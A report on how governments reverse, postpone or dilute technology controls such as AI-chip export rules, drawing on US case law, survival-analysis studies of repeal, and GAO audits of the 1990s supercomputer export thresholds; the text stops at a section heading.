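# Reversing and Relaxing Technology Controls: What Elections Change, and How to Tell Evidence-Led Relaxation from Dilution

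## What a technology control is and how it can be undone

A technology control is a government restriction on making, selling, exporting or using a technology, intended to protect security or safety. Examples include export licences for advanced computer chips and safety duties on companies that build AI systems. Such controls rarely stay fixed, because technologies spread and get cheaper, companies complain of lost sales, and governments lose elections to rivals who opposed the restriction from the start.

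For any control, we can ask how likely a change of government is to reverse it, and whether a loosening, whoever carries it out, follows from evidence or only weakens protection. A change of government here means a transfer of executive or legislative power to another party, coalition or leader.

An invented case shows why the answers can differ. Suppose a country requires a licence to export a precise industrial sensor because foreign armies could use it to guide missiles. The opposition wins an election, orders tests, publishes results showing that several foreign makers now sell an equally precise sensor to anyone, and drops the licence. Now suppose instead that there is no election, and the ministers who introduced the licence change it to cover only sensors at least twice as precise as before. They do this because the country's only manufacturer asked them to, and they publish nothing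 about missiles or foreign suppliers. A count of what new governments repeal would include the first change, which is well founded, and miss the second, which reduces the protection.

### The instruments, from hardest to easiest to undo

How easily a government can undo a control depends a good deal on the legal instrument used to impose it. A treaty is hard to amend because other states must agree, but a government can sometimes leave one quickly. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member withdraw on 90 days' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Governments stay in mostly because of the diplomatic consequences of leaving.

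A single government cannot undo a European Union regulation, which applies directly in all 27 member states. The European Commission must propose the change, and both the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, must approve it. A national election can change only one government's vote in the Council. The process often takes more than a year, though the institutions can act faster when they choose to.

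The number of votes needed to repeal a national statute varies by country. In a parliamentary system, a government with a secure majority can repeal a law within months. In the United States, both chambers of Congress and the president must normally agree, and 60 of the 100 senators must be willing to end debate. In *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making*, the law professor Richard Pierce (2026) calls that threshold "nearly impossible" to cross, and thinks a president can expect at most a few party-line statutes, on taxing and spending, in the first two years of a term. The same obstacle stops Congress from writing new controls into law. American states can change their own laws without Congress. Colorado replaced its AI Act in May 2026, about two years after passing it, as *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) notes.

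A durable statute may also contain very little of the control itself. Legislatures often tell a department to keep a list of restricted goods and let it decide what goes on the list. The details of the control are then in an agency rule, a binding regulation that a department issues under powers given by statute. To issue, amend or rescind an ordinary rule, a US agency must publish a proposal, take public comments and explain the final version. Pierce explains that the courts also require the agency to disclose the data it relies on and answer well-supported criticism. A repeal can easily take a year, even before anyone sues. Congress can act faster against recent rules, because the Congressional Review Act of 1996 lets it strike them down by simple majorities if the president signs.

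Where a rule requires a licence, officials decide applications according to a licensing policy. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless the applicant shows exceptional grounds, while under case-by-case review they judge each application on its merits. Switching from the first to the second can open a market without changing the licence requirement. If the policy is part of a published regulation, the agency has to amend the text to make that switch, but officials can also approve more applications under the existing wording without having to publish anything.

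An executive order is a US president's written instruction to federal agencies. A later president can revoke it alone, on the first day in office. The president need not give reasons, because the Supreme Court has consistently held that the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which governs how agencies make rules, does not bind the president. Pierce cites a count of 137 statutes that give the president power to act directly. But rules that agencies have already issued under a revoked order remain in force until the agencies rescind them.

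The easiest controls to undo are guidance, internal memoranda and institutes that a minister set up without a statute, because the responsible official can rewrite or close them. Outsiders usually have no legal standing to object. For example, North Carolina's framework for the state's own use of AI directs agencies to notify people whom a system may affect but, by its own terms, creates no enforceable right. A 2024 federal memorandum required agencies to give people notice of AI use, a way to opt out, human review and a route of appeal. Gaikwad and colleagues report that its April 2025 replacement kept appeal and human oversight but removed notice and opt-out.

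### Why US export rules are easier to change than other rules

A new US administration that wants to scrap an ordinary rule must give written reasons, which a court may review. The leading authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983). In 1977 the Department of Transportation had ordered carmakers to fit passive restraints, meaning airbags or automatic seatbelts. Its safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimated that the devices could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. A new administration took office in January 1981. In February the new transportation secretary reopened the rule, in April NHTSA delayed it by a year and proposed to rescind it, and in October NHTSA did so.

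NHTSA's reason had some substance. It had expected airbags in 60% of new cars, but manufacturers now planned to put automatic belts in about 99%, and owners could detach most of these belts and leave them detached. The agency said it could no longer predict that more people would wear belts, and it did not think the rule justified its cost of about $1 billion.

All nine justices faulted the agency for rescinding the rule without considering simply requiring airbags, which it still accepted were effective. Five justices also held that NHTSA had dismissed the detachable belts too quickly. An automatic belt keeps working until somebody disconnects it, so inertia favours its use, whereas inertia works against the use of a manual belt. The majority accepted that "serious uncertainties" can justify a repeal if the record supports them and the agency explains its reasoning, but merely reciting the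 words "substantial uncertainty" is not enough. Justice Rehnquist, writing for the other four, replied that a change of administration is "a perfectly reasonable basis" for reassessing a rule's costs and benefits. The two positions are closer than they look, because the majority did not object to the political motive. It sent the matter back because the agency's analysis was missing, and the agency remained free to reach the same result with better reasons.

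The Court relied on the duty to give reasons in a unanimous 2025 decision, but Pierce thinks the duty is vulnerable. The APA's text requires only a "concise general statement" of a rule's basis and purpose, and a Court that reads statutes literally could return to its 1935 position, when it upheld an agency's action because a plausible justification might have existed.

Export controls fall almost entirely outside this system. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls on goods with civil and military uses, acts under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Section 1762 of that act exempts the functions it covers from the APA's notice-and-comment requirements and its provisions on judicial review, with two narrow exceptions. The president must tell one Senate and one House committee about any proposed amendment in advance and explain its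 purpose, but the section gives the committees no veto. BIS invoked the exemption in January 2026 when it eased licensing for certain AI chips in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on the day of publication. According to a volume from the National Academies Press, the Export Administration Act of 1979 already shielded the Commerce Department's decisions from ordinary court review.

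Opponents of relaxing a control have tested whether courts can review the decision. In January 2020 the State Department moved computer files for 3D-printed guns from its own list of controlled arms to the Commerce Department's less restrictive regime. Twenty-two states and the District of Columbia sued, and a district court blocked the transfer. The Ninth Circuit lifted the block by two votes to one in *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2021), because Congress had put both departments' decisions beyond judicial review. The dissenting judge objected that the new system would now escape appropriate oversight. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2021) then published a notice of the ruling to tell exporters that jurisdiction over the files had changed. The agencies had invited comments on the transfer, and Commerce had responded by tightening its final rule so that files posted online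 stayed under control. Under the ruling, Commerce could have ignored those comments without facing review in court.

Challengers can still sue on the narrow ground that an agency acted *ultra vires*, that is, plainly outside its legal powers. A Chinese textile company made this claim after the Commerce Department barred it from receiving US exports over alleged forced labour. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo* (2022), the D.C. Circuit federal appeals court held that such a claim must show a violation of a "clear and mandatory" statutory limit. Ordinary mistakes in reading the statute or finding the facts are not enough, and judges give the executive extra deference on foreign policy and security. Someone challenging a relaxation rather than a restriction would face the same standard.

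The exemption is equally useful for tightening controls. On 15 November 2026 BIS announced, in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), new limits on Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. The limits were in force four days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The public had 60 days to comment, but only after the rule had taken effect, as the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. There is a decent argument for this speed, since a month's warning of a new restriction gives buyers a month to stock up. Section 1762 treats loosening the same way, although the argument does not apply there, because exporters lose some sales during a delay but the protection stays in place.

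### The forms a reversal takes

A reversal removes a control or its practical effect. The most visible form is formal repeal, in which the government deletes the text by whatever steps the instrument requires, but this may come last. On 13 May 2025, BIS announced that its officials would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips from the final days of the Biden administration. Companies had been due to begin complying two days later. In its press release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS promised a formal repeal at a later date. The law firm Baker McKenzie pointed out in *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule* that the text of the regulations had not changed, although the announcement appeared to restore the earlier rules for compliance purposes.

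The repeal came eighteen months later, in the November 2026 rule. It removed the worldwide licence requirement and a control on model weights, the numerical parameters of a trained AI model, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Until then, companies were relying on an instruction to enforcement staff, which a later official could have withdrawn without changing the regulation.

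Postponement changes the date a duty takes effect but keeps the duty in law. It is easiest before the duty applies, when nobody yet depends on the protection. A delay can end in reinstatement or repeal, and the seatbelt rule's history includes both. In 1976 one transport secretary suspended the passive-restraint requirement in favour of a trial with up to 500,000 cars, and his successor reimposed it within months of taking office. A one-year delay in April 1981 led to repeal that autumn.

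A bill can also lapse when a legislature's term ends before the final vote. This removes no existing control, but the planned safeguard is still lost if the next government does not reintroduce the bill. Budget cuts can weaken controls already in force. For example, a licence requirement may remain law after the staff who inspect shipments have left. Even without such cuts, a requirement may not be carried out in practice. Gaikwad and colleagues cite a review that found public records confirming implementation of fewer than 40% of 45 federal AI requirements.

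Finally, a government can raise the threshold, the technical level above which a control applies. The rest of the text stays the same, but the control covers fewer products. This change is hard to judge from the text alone, because a fixed threshold catches more ordinary products as technology improves. A higher threshold may restore the control's original scope, or it may release the products the control was written for.

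### Evidence-led relaxation and dilution

A relaxation loosens a control but, unlike a full reversal, leaves part of it in place. A relaxation is evidence-led if the government justifies it with published findings about the risk the control was meant to reduce or about whether the control still works. These findings often concern foreign availability, the extent to which buyers can get a comparable product from suppliers outside the controlling country. Dilution occurs when a government loosens a control and lowers protection without showing that the risk has fallen, that the control has failed or that another safeguard replaces it.

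These definitions depend on what a government shows, not on whether its decision is wise. Ministers may openly decide that a control costs more in lost trade than its protection is worth. That choice can be defensible, but it is still dilution because the risk remains. An evidence-led relaxation, meanwhile, can rest on findings that later prove mistaken.

The seatbelt case also shows that real evidence can support less than a government wants. NHTSA's findings cast doubt on detachable belts. The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that these findings, taken at face value, justified no more than an amendment to disallow that design, because they gave no reason to reject airbags. The agency had allowed detachable belts at a manufacturer's request, after assurances that safety would not suffer. That concession helped produce the evidence for abandoning the whole requirement.

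Official vocabulary is little help in telling evidence-led relaxation from dilution. Governments describe both as simplification, modernisation or adjustment, and the words may be accurate, since deleting a duplicate form simplifies a rule and so does deleting the duty that the form recorded. In its January 2026 chip rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that it was "adjusting" its review policy, a word that could equally describe a tightening. The headline of its May 2025 announcement paired the rescission of the AI Diffusion Rule with a claim to strengthen chip controls. BIS justified the rescission by citing burdens on companies, harm to innovation and damage to diplomatic relations, and on the same day it issued guidance on Huawei chips and on the diversion of goods to forbidden buyers. Whether that guidance made up for the lost licence requirement depends on how many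 chips each would have kept from such buyers, and the announcement contained no estimate of either.

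## How often laws and executive orders are undone after power changes hands

Political scientists have found that presidents leave most of the executive orders they inherit in force. Congress seldom repeals a whole law, but it fairly often removes parts of one.

### Survival analysis and the hazard rate

The share of past policies that a later government has repealed is a misleading measure, because it counts a law passed last year as a survivor alongside one passed in 1950. Many researchers therefore use survival analysis (also called event history analysis), which epidemiologists use to study how long patients live after a treatment. McCammon (1998), in *Using Event History Analysis in Historical Research*, illustrates the method with the passage of protective legislation for women.

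The basic measure is the hazard rate, the share of policies in force at the start of a period that end during it. Suppose a country adopts 100 controls in the same year. In the first four-year term the government repeals 10 of them, a hazard of 10%. A rival party wins the next election and repeals 18 of the remaining 90, a hazard of 20%. In the third term the government repeals 9 of the remaining 72, a hazard of 12.5%. The third term had fewer repeals than the first but a higher hazard, because fewer controls were left. A control's chance of lasting all three terms is 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.875, or 63%. If another control is only six years old when the study ends, it counts towards the first term's hazard but not the later ones, so the calculation doesn't require guessing how long it will last.

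Researchers then estimate the percentage by which political conditions raise or lower the hazard. If divided government lowers the hazard by 25%, a hazard of 20% becomes 15%.

### Executive orders

Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, applied survival analysis to the revocation of executive orders between 1937 and 2013. She found evidence that how long an order lasts depends on both fixed features of the order and the changing political climate. For example, orders lasted longer if the president who signed them faced a Congress controlled by the other party. She attributes this to such presidents moderating their orders to avoid provoking Congress, which leaves later presidents less to object to.

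In *Executive Action that Lasts*, Lowande and Poznansky corrected Thrower's data and extended them to January 2021. About 75% of the nearly 6,500 orders in the extended data had never been revoked, but many of these no longer stand as written. According to the manuscript *Between Two Fires*, presidents altered half of all orders from 1949 to 2013. They revoked 31%, amended 21% and superseded 9%, with some orders in more than one group.

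The 75% figure pools orders that have outlasted a dozen presidents with orders that had not yet been through a change of president, so it also doesn't measure the chance that an order survives an election. Lowande and Poznansky come closer by modelling what happens to an order in the next full presidential term. The average probability of revocation in that term was 11%. It was about 4.5 percentage points higher when the next president came from the opposing party, but even then most orders survived.

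They also asked whether presidents are less likely to revoke orders with irreversible effects. To test this, they compared orders that themselves release, move or redesignate government assets or personnel, for instance by selling land, declassifying documents or deploying troops, with all other orders. Presidents revoked 21% of the first group, which made up about 41% of orders, and 30% of the rest. After adjusting for political conditions, the gap in the next presidential term was 6.6 percentage points. A change of party seemed to raise revocation mainly among orders with reversible effects, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out an equal increase in both groups.

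It is unclear how far the 9-point gap applies to technology controls. The coding rules classify orders continuing export controls as changeable, and orders imposing sanctions or blocking property as hard to reverse. Yet a president can lift sanctions too, so the gap reflects differences between kinds of government business as well as the difficulty of undoing what an order did.

One order also distorts the counts. In 1986 President Reagan used it to revoke more than 360 old orders, about 23% of all revocations in Thrower's original data. The White House described them as "obsolete or inactive", so this was closer to routine cleanup than to reversing a rival's policies. When Thrower left that order out, her main effects weakened. Lowande and Poznansky also found that the estimated effects could change direction depending on which control variables they included. The result that held up best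 was that presidents revoke more orders from predecessors they disagree with, though the size of that effect is much less certain.

In the 1955–2013 data behind *Between Two Fires*, an order had, on average, a 1.1% chance of being revoked in any given year. At that constant rate, presidents would revoke about 4% of orders within four years and 28% within thirty. The 11% figure for the next presidential term is well above 4%, which suggests that orders are most at risk when they are new, although the two data sets cover different periods. The manuscript also reports that presidents revoke fewer orders and amend more instead when Congress is better able to retaliate. A president facing such a Congress may therefore loosen a control rather than remove it.

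These averages may be too low for the present. *Between Two Fires* counts 25 Clinton orders that George W. Bush revoked in his first year, 9 Bush orders that Obama revoked in 2009 and 11 Obama orders that Trump revoked on taking office in 2017. On the first day of his second term, which none of the statistical studies covers, Trump overturned 78 of President Biden's orders and other directives, including the 2023 order on AI, according to a student review at Bowdoin College.

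### Statutes and federal programmes

The political scientist Jordan Ragusa tracked when Congress formally repealed any provision of landmark US laws enacted between 1951 and 2006 (*The Likelihood of “Repealing Health Care”*, LegBranch, 2010). The risk of repeal rose for about ten years after enactment and then fell for the rest of a law's life. It was 25% lower under divided party control and 20% lower when the party that had passed the law still held at least one chamber.

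Ragusa used the model to forecast the chance that the next Congress would repeal some of the Affordable Care Act (ACA), the health insurance law Democrats had just passed. He put it at 52% if Republicans won only the House and 59% if they won both chambers. For the Congress after the 2012 election, the chance was 69% if Republicans won full control of government. These numbers look high because "some repeal" meant losing at least one of roughly 1,300 provisions, and Democrats already wanted to drop one of them, a tax-reporting duty for businesses. The forecast for a short law containing a single control would presumably have been much lower. The forecasts differed by only 17 points between the best and worst election outcomes for the law's supporters.

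Republicans won full control of Congress and the presidency in 2016, after six years of pledges to repeal the Affordable Care Act and more than fifty symbolic votes. They still failed to repeal most of it (Ragusa and Birkhead, *Congress in Reverse*), but they reduced the penalty for going without insurance to $0. Scheffler (2024) argues that the law has lost so many significant sections that it is now far more modest than the version the president signed. A count of full repeals would miss these changes.

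*Understanding when and why Congress repeals laws* (Ragusa and Birkhead, 2015) covers a longer period, using newspapers and reference works to identify major repeals from 1877 to 2012. Repeals became more likely as the coalition that had passed a law lost its seats. But the majority party's unity and a long spell in opposition before it took power had the largest effects, and each strengthened the other. When Republicans took both chambers in 1995 after decades mostly in the minority, a one-standard-deviation increase in their unity raised the estimated probability of repeal by 208%, roughly tripling it. For a majority that had held both chambers throughout the previous decade, greater unity made no difference.

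Unified control of the White House and Congress only weakly predicted repeal. Ragusa, in *Undoing Past Policies*, explains why repeal is hard even for a party that holds both. The sponsors of a new law can adjust its contents and trade favours until they have a majority, whereas a straight repeal offers legislators a yes-or-no vote on returning to the old policy. By then the law has beneficiaries who will fight to keep it, and the party that passed it will defend it as part of its brand even if it works badly. In a comparison of bills introduced over 60 years, repeals were less likely to pass either chamber than new laws, amendments, reauthorisations or spending bills.

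Resistance from beneficiaries would explain why the risk of repeal falls after a decade. The earlier rise probably reflects the time opponents need to win power. Some laws are repealed much sooner. Congress repealed the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act the year after passing it, according to Econlib's *The 1989 Repeal of an Entitlement*.

Ragusa and Birkhead also looked for evidence that Congress repeals laws to fix defective ones, and found little. Ragusa calls lawmakers' claims to be doing so "cheap talk". Any particular repeal may still have had good grounds. But given this pattern, a legislator's stated wish to repair a law is weak evidence that the law is broken, and we need to look at the findings behind the claim.

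Federal spending programmes follow a similar course. Berry, Burden and Howell (2010), in *After Enactment*, studied 2,059 of them, created between 1971 and 2003. Cuts, alterations and terminations were more frequent when control of Congress switched parties, according to the University of Chicago's *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*. According to a Niskanen Center discussion of the study, a programme had about a 4–5% chance of being changed or ended in each of its first ten years, and about a 1% chance of being ended. Compounded over a decade, those rates imply that Congress changed or ended 34–40% of programmes but ended only about 10%. About 15% had ended within twenty years. A constant 1% a year would have produced 18%, so the risk of termination seems to have fallen in the second decade.

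These rates don't measure how much difference adopting a policy makes, because governments may adopt a rejected policy later anyway. *How long do policy changes matter?* estimates this difference by comparing referendums that narrowly passed with ones that narrowly failed. A century later, just under 80% of the policies that had narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that had narrowly failed. Passing therefore raised the chance that a policy was in force a century later by about 40 percentage points, half of what one might infer from the survival rate alone.

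Putting a control in a statute may protect it less than the usual comparison with executive orders suggests. Thrower, like most, describes executive orders as less durable than laws or regulations. Foster's *Persistent unilateral action* accepts that statutes may be harder to reverse but argues that the comparison is partly misleading. In Foster's model, a strong interest group can get a law through Congress, while a weak one has to settle for an order from a friendly president. When an opposed president takes office, the weak group loses its policy because it is weak, and it might have lost a statute too. The exception is a policy that makes its supporters stronger. The Obama administration told prosecutors not to spend resources enforcing federal drug law against cannabis businesses that were legal under state law, and the industry grew. Trump's attorney general withdrew the instructions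 in January 2018, but two years later there was no evident return to enforcement.

If Foster is right, we should ask who gains from a control and whether their influence is growing. Export licence restrictions often have weak political support, because their benefit is harm that does not happen, while their cost falls on identifiable companies. Relaxing the restrictions gives those companies new revenue and a reason to resist if the next government tries to restore them.

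### Why releasing something is harder to undo than restricting it

Lowande and Poznansky distinguish a policy, which tells officials what to do from now on, from its outcomes, which have already happened. An outcome is irreversible if it remains after the policy is repealed. A president who revokes an order always changes the policy and earns credit for opposing it, but the revocation cannot bring back land the government has sold or make a published document secret again. It may not change much in the future either, if the government has already disposed of most of what it had. Presidents revoke fewer orders with irreversible outcomes, which Lowande and Poznansky attribute to their having less to gain from doing so.

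The same reasoning applies to technology controls. Take an invented case in which a foreign buyer wants 100,000 restricted machines a year. If the government refuses all exports for four years, the buyer has none when a new government takes office. If it approves all the sales, the buyer has 400,000, and the new government can only stop further deliveries. A later government can lift a restriction at any time, but it cannot take back what was exported under a relaxation.

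The strength of the asymmetry depends on what was released. Machines wear out and become obsolete. If a quarter of the surviving machines went out of use each year, about 127,000 of the 400,000 would still be working four years after the restriction returned. Knowledge does not wear out, and a design file can be copied without limit, so a successor can recover almost nothing once the file has spread. Rented access is the easiest to withdraw, because a supplier that keeps its machines at home can cut a customer off, though it cannot erase what the customer has already made or learned.

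A government that relaxes a control shortly before losing an election can constrain its successor more than one that tightens a control. A mistaken relaxation is harder to correct than a mistaken restriction of the same size, which is a reason to ask for better evidence before relaxing a control.

### When a restriction leaves lasting effects

The asymmetry does not always hold, and Lowande and Poznansky describe an exception. Since 1997 the US government has passed surplus military equipment to local police. In 2015 President Obama banned the transfer of some items and recalled others, including grenade launchers and tracked armoured vehicles. After the police returned them, the Defense Department had most of them destroyed because the armed forces had no use for them and storage was expensive. Trump revoked the order in 2017, but this had no practical effect on the distribution of equipment.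 Obama's restriction had lasting effects because it applied to equipment already in use. Most export controls only stop future deliveries, so lifting them does not raise this problem.

A more serious objection is that a foreign customer that cannot buy restricted machines has a reason to pay somebody else to develop them. If that succeeds, the new supplier's factories and trained engineers remain after the restriction ends, and the original exporter may never win the customer back. Lowande and Poznansky mention a similar suggestion that President Trump's tariffs reorganised supply chains in ways that may outlast the tariffs. In the invented case, the government that takes office after four years of refusals could approve every sale and find that the buyer no longer wants the machines.

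This objection shows that waiting also does harm, but that harm differs from the harm of a delivery in two ways. First, a delivery is irreversible as soon as it happens, whereas a rival industry takes years to build, so a government that lifts a restriction early can avoid most of the damage. This difference shrinks the longer the restriction lasts. Second, we know that a machine left the country because the government approved its export, but a foreign industry might have grown anyway, with subsidies from a government that wanted its own suppliers. Only the extra growth caused by the restriction counts against it. That growth is difficult to estimate, and both exporters and officials have an interest in the answer.

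The asymmetry therefore concerns what a later government can undo, not which policy is better. Even if a restriction is easy to lift, its drawbacks may outweigh the protection it provides.

### How far the findings carry over to technology controls

Few of the policies in these studies are technology controls, which is the studies' main weakness for this report. The details of such controls are usually set in agency rules and licensing policies, while the studies count executive orders, statutes and spending programmes. US export rules resemble executive orders in that officials can change them without public comment or ordinary court review. The reversal rate for executive orders may therefore be the better starting point for export rules, though that is a judgement by analogy. Among statutes, the nearest match may be laws passed for wartime purposes. Ragusa and Birkhead found that Congress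 often repeals these soon after the war ends, but a rivalry over technology may have no such obvious end.

Formal repeal is also a poor measure of whether a control still works. BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule eighteen months before its repeal, so a researcher who used the repeal date would place the rule's end too late. In the cannabis case, by contrast, a formal withdrawal changed little in practice.

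The studies that give repeal rates for orders, statutes and programmes are all American, and there seems to be no comparable count for parliamentary systems. *EU law revisions and legislative drift* (Borghetto and Mäder, 2014) examines revisions of EU law, but no single election can replace the EU's lawmakers as it can a national government. For Westminster-style parliaments, we can only reason from their rules. A government with a secure majority can repeal a law without opposition votes, so party turnover should matter more there than in Congress. But companies and citizens who benefit from a law will still defend it, and a new government's time in parliament is limited. The American rates are probably still too low for statutes in these countries.

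## Supercomputer export limits, 1993 to 2002

Between 1993 and January 2002, US presidents revised the export rules for powerful computers seven times and raised the threshold for countries such as China and Russia nearly a thousandfold. Bill Clinton, a Democrat, made the first six revisions, and George W. Bush, a Republican, made the seventh. These totals come from *Export Controls* (2002), one of a series of audits by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which checks the executive branch's work for Congress. Partway through this period, Congress passed a law specifying the evidence a president must supply for each increase, so the case is a rare test of whether such a requirement works.

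The threshold was a number of MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. This is a computer's raw speed on paper, and its speed on a real task may be quite different. For scale, a personal computer with a 350-megahertz Pentium II chip, a model of the late 1990s, rated about 408 MTOPS. By 1995 the general threshold stood at 1,500. After that, exporters selling to China, Russia and similar countries needed a licence above these levels:

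| Announced | President | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Military buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | Clinton | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | Clinton | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | Clinton | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | Clinton | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | Clinton | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | Bush | 190,000 | 190,000 |

### The 1996 increase and the Stanford study

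The January 1996 rules sorted countries into four tiers by risk. Tier 1 held 28 countries, mainly in Western Europe but also including Japan, Canada and Australia, and exporters needed no licence to sell to them. Tier 2 held 106 countries, including South Korea and most of Latin America, and exporters needed a licence only for computers above 10,000 MTOPS. Tier 3 held 50 countries that worried US officials more, among them China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel. Tier 4 held seven states, including Iran and North Korea, which were under a near-total embargo.

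Officials set the thresholds using a 1995 Stanford University study that the Commerce and Defense Departments had commissioned. The study concluded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already too widespread to control, and that computers of 7,000 MTOPS would be by 1997.

GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found no data or analysis behind this conclusion. The Stanford team defined uncontrollability by comparing how hard it was to track computers with what government and industry were willing to pay for tracking, but never estimated the cost. Their cut-offs were also vague. For example, they thought tracking might become difficult at anywhere from 200 units to several thousand.

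The two departments had also asked the team to assess what countries of concern could do with the machines, but the team covered only American military uses. The lead author told GAO that the US government did not collect enough information on other countries. The Defense Department did not carry out its own threat assessment either, and a former official said this was because nobody had asked it to. Scientists at the Energy Department's laboratories had gathered material on how such computers could help countries design nuclear weapons, but the officials revising the controls did not use it. The Energy Department finished a formal study in June 1998, two and a half years after the change. The study concluded that China's nuclear programme had the most to gain, particularly if a treaty banned test explosions.

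The Defense Department replied that the Stanford study was only one of many sources. GAO had reviewed all four sources that officials named and said the Stanford study was the only one they had cited consistently.

The thresholds are hard to reconcile with the study. A 2,000-MTOPS limit for military buyers was futile if nobody could control a 4,000-MTOPS computer, and officials could not explain to GAO how they had chosen that limit. If the limit could work, however, the case for freeing civilian sales up to 7,000 MTOPS was weaker than they claimed.

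### What companies sold without a licence

Commerce approved 395 export licences for these computers in fiscal year 1995 and 42 in fiscal year 1997, although exports grew rapidly. From January 1996 to September 1997, American companies shipped 77 of the machines to China and 19 to India, all without individual licences.

Exporters now had to decide whether the buyer was civilian or military when selling a computer rated between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. This was difficult in China, where sometimes only the US government had the information needed to tell the two apart. Companies also sold through resellers, and some reported the reseller to the government as the final user.

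Seventeen computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. In July 1998 the Justice Department announced that an IBM subsidiary, IBM East Europe/Asia Ltd., had pleaded guilty to 17 counts of violating export laws and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million. The 1996 rules did not permit sales to a weapons laboratory, but they let exporters judge for themselves whether they needed a licence, so officials no longer routinely examined the buyer before shipment.

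Inspections after delivery were a poor substitute. A visiting official could confirm that a computer was still in the building, but could not tell what it was calculating. China allowed no visits until June 1998, when it reportedly agreed to them, and by January 2002 the Commerce Department still had more than 700 checks to carry out there.

### The evidence Congress asked for

Congress responded in November 1997, in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1998. Exporters now had to notify Commerce before shipping any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to tier 3. If Commerce, Defense, Energy or State objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence.

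The same act dealt with future increases. A president who wanted to raise the threshold had to send Congress a report that at least:

- addressed how far computers between the old and new levels were available from other countries;
- addressed all potential military uses of computers at the new level;
- assessed how those uses would affect US national security.

Congress attached no penalty to an incomplete report. The president kept the power to raise the threshold, and Congress could stop him only by passing another law, which he could veto.

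The first requirement draws on the foreign availability test in the Export Administration Act of 1979. Under that act, foreign products count only if controlled countries can get them without restriction, in sufficient quantity and of comparable quality, so that the American control no longer achieves its purpose. In a formal assessment, the assessor therefore finds foreign makers of a comparable product, then checks how many units they can supply and whether their governments restrict sales to the same destinations. Commerce's regulations provide for such assessments, but the 1998 act did not require the department to carry one out.

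In a companion audit, also titled *Export Controls* (1998), GAO made its own assessment of computers of 2,000 to 7,000 MTOPS and concluded that tier 3 countries could not get them freely from foreign sources. It collected market data and interviewed manufacturers and foreign officials. American firms' subsidiaries dominated sales abroad, and their only global competitors were three Japanese companies. Two reported no sales to tier 3, and the third gave figures too broad to use. One German company had made a few sales there. Japan and Germany both had export controls similar to the American ones, and US manufacturers could name no tier 3 sale they had lost to a foreign rival. China, India and Russia built their own computers, but in small numbers and of lower quality.

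Commerce dismissed foreign availability as a "Cold War concept" that made little sense in global markets, and preferred to ask whether a product was available worldwide. GAO pointed out that Commerce itself had told Congress in March 1998 that effective controls had to be set above the level of foreign availability. Under Commerce's preferred test, American products count too, so the more freely American companies sell their computers, the more available those computers become and the stronger the case for freeing the next model from controls. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency similarly told GAO that the United States helps create foreign availability by exporting computers and parts.

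### Four increases in eighteen months

Clinton raised the threshold four times between July 1999 and January 2001. His first report under the new law was the most complete, but GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) found that it addressed two of the three requirements. The White House conceded that computers at every performance level had military uses, and that it would still need to control those in the newly freed range if they were not so widely available. But it did not assess how those uses would affect national security, arguing instead that the American military depended on a strong computer industry. GAO agreed that the industry mattered, but this did not answer what Congress had asked, and tier 3 countries bought only about 6% of US exports of these machines.

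The report also did not define "widely available." The new civilian threshold of 12,300 MTOPS matched the expected performance of an eight-processor computer using an Intel chip due in mid-2000. Eight-processor machines had gone on sale only in the summer of 1999. The Defense Department said manufacturers would produce four- and eight-processor systems in the millions, but an industry study it had used forecast about 550,000 four-processor systems and fewer than 200,000 eight-processor systems in 2000. Three of the largest sellers also told GAO that customers had to return to them to add processors, which would have given the sellers a chance to track the machines.

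The analysis behind the two increases in 2000 was less thorough. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), the August report covered only 22 of the 172 known military applications that ran on computers up to 28,000 MTOPS. A 1998 study sponsored by the Defense and Commerce Departments had listed all 172. The Defense agency responsible for that part of the report took its information from the same study and said it lacked the resources to do its own review.

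Clinton announced his last increase, to 85,000 MTOPS, on 10 January 2001, ten days before he left office. GAO's Susan Westin testified at a hearing in March that he had again failed to address all the military uses or assess their effect on security (Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, *High Performance Computer Export Controls*, 2001). She took no position on whether 85,000 was the right level, because GAO had examined only the justification.

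The January 2001 change also raised the notification threshold to 85,000 MTOPS, so the government would no longer hear in advance about any sale that did not need a licence. Exporters had filed more than 3,700 notifications between February 1998 and September 2000. Agencies had required a licence application in 204 of these cases and then declined to approve 165. Commerce and Defense officials saw the small proportion as a sign that the process was of little use. This argument is weak, because a screening system is meant to let most sales through and catch the few dangerous ones. It is unknown whether these 165 were dangerous, because nobody had studied what such exports did for the buyers.

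Fred Thompson, the committee's Republican chairman, complained that the country was "flying blind". He also noted that Congress had until the next day to stop the change, but the increase stood.

### The January 2002 increase

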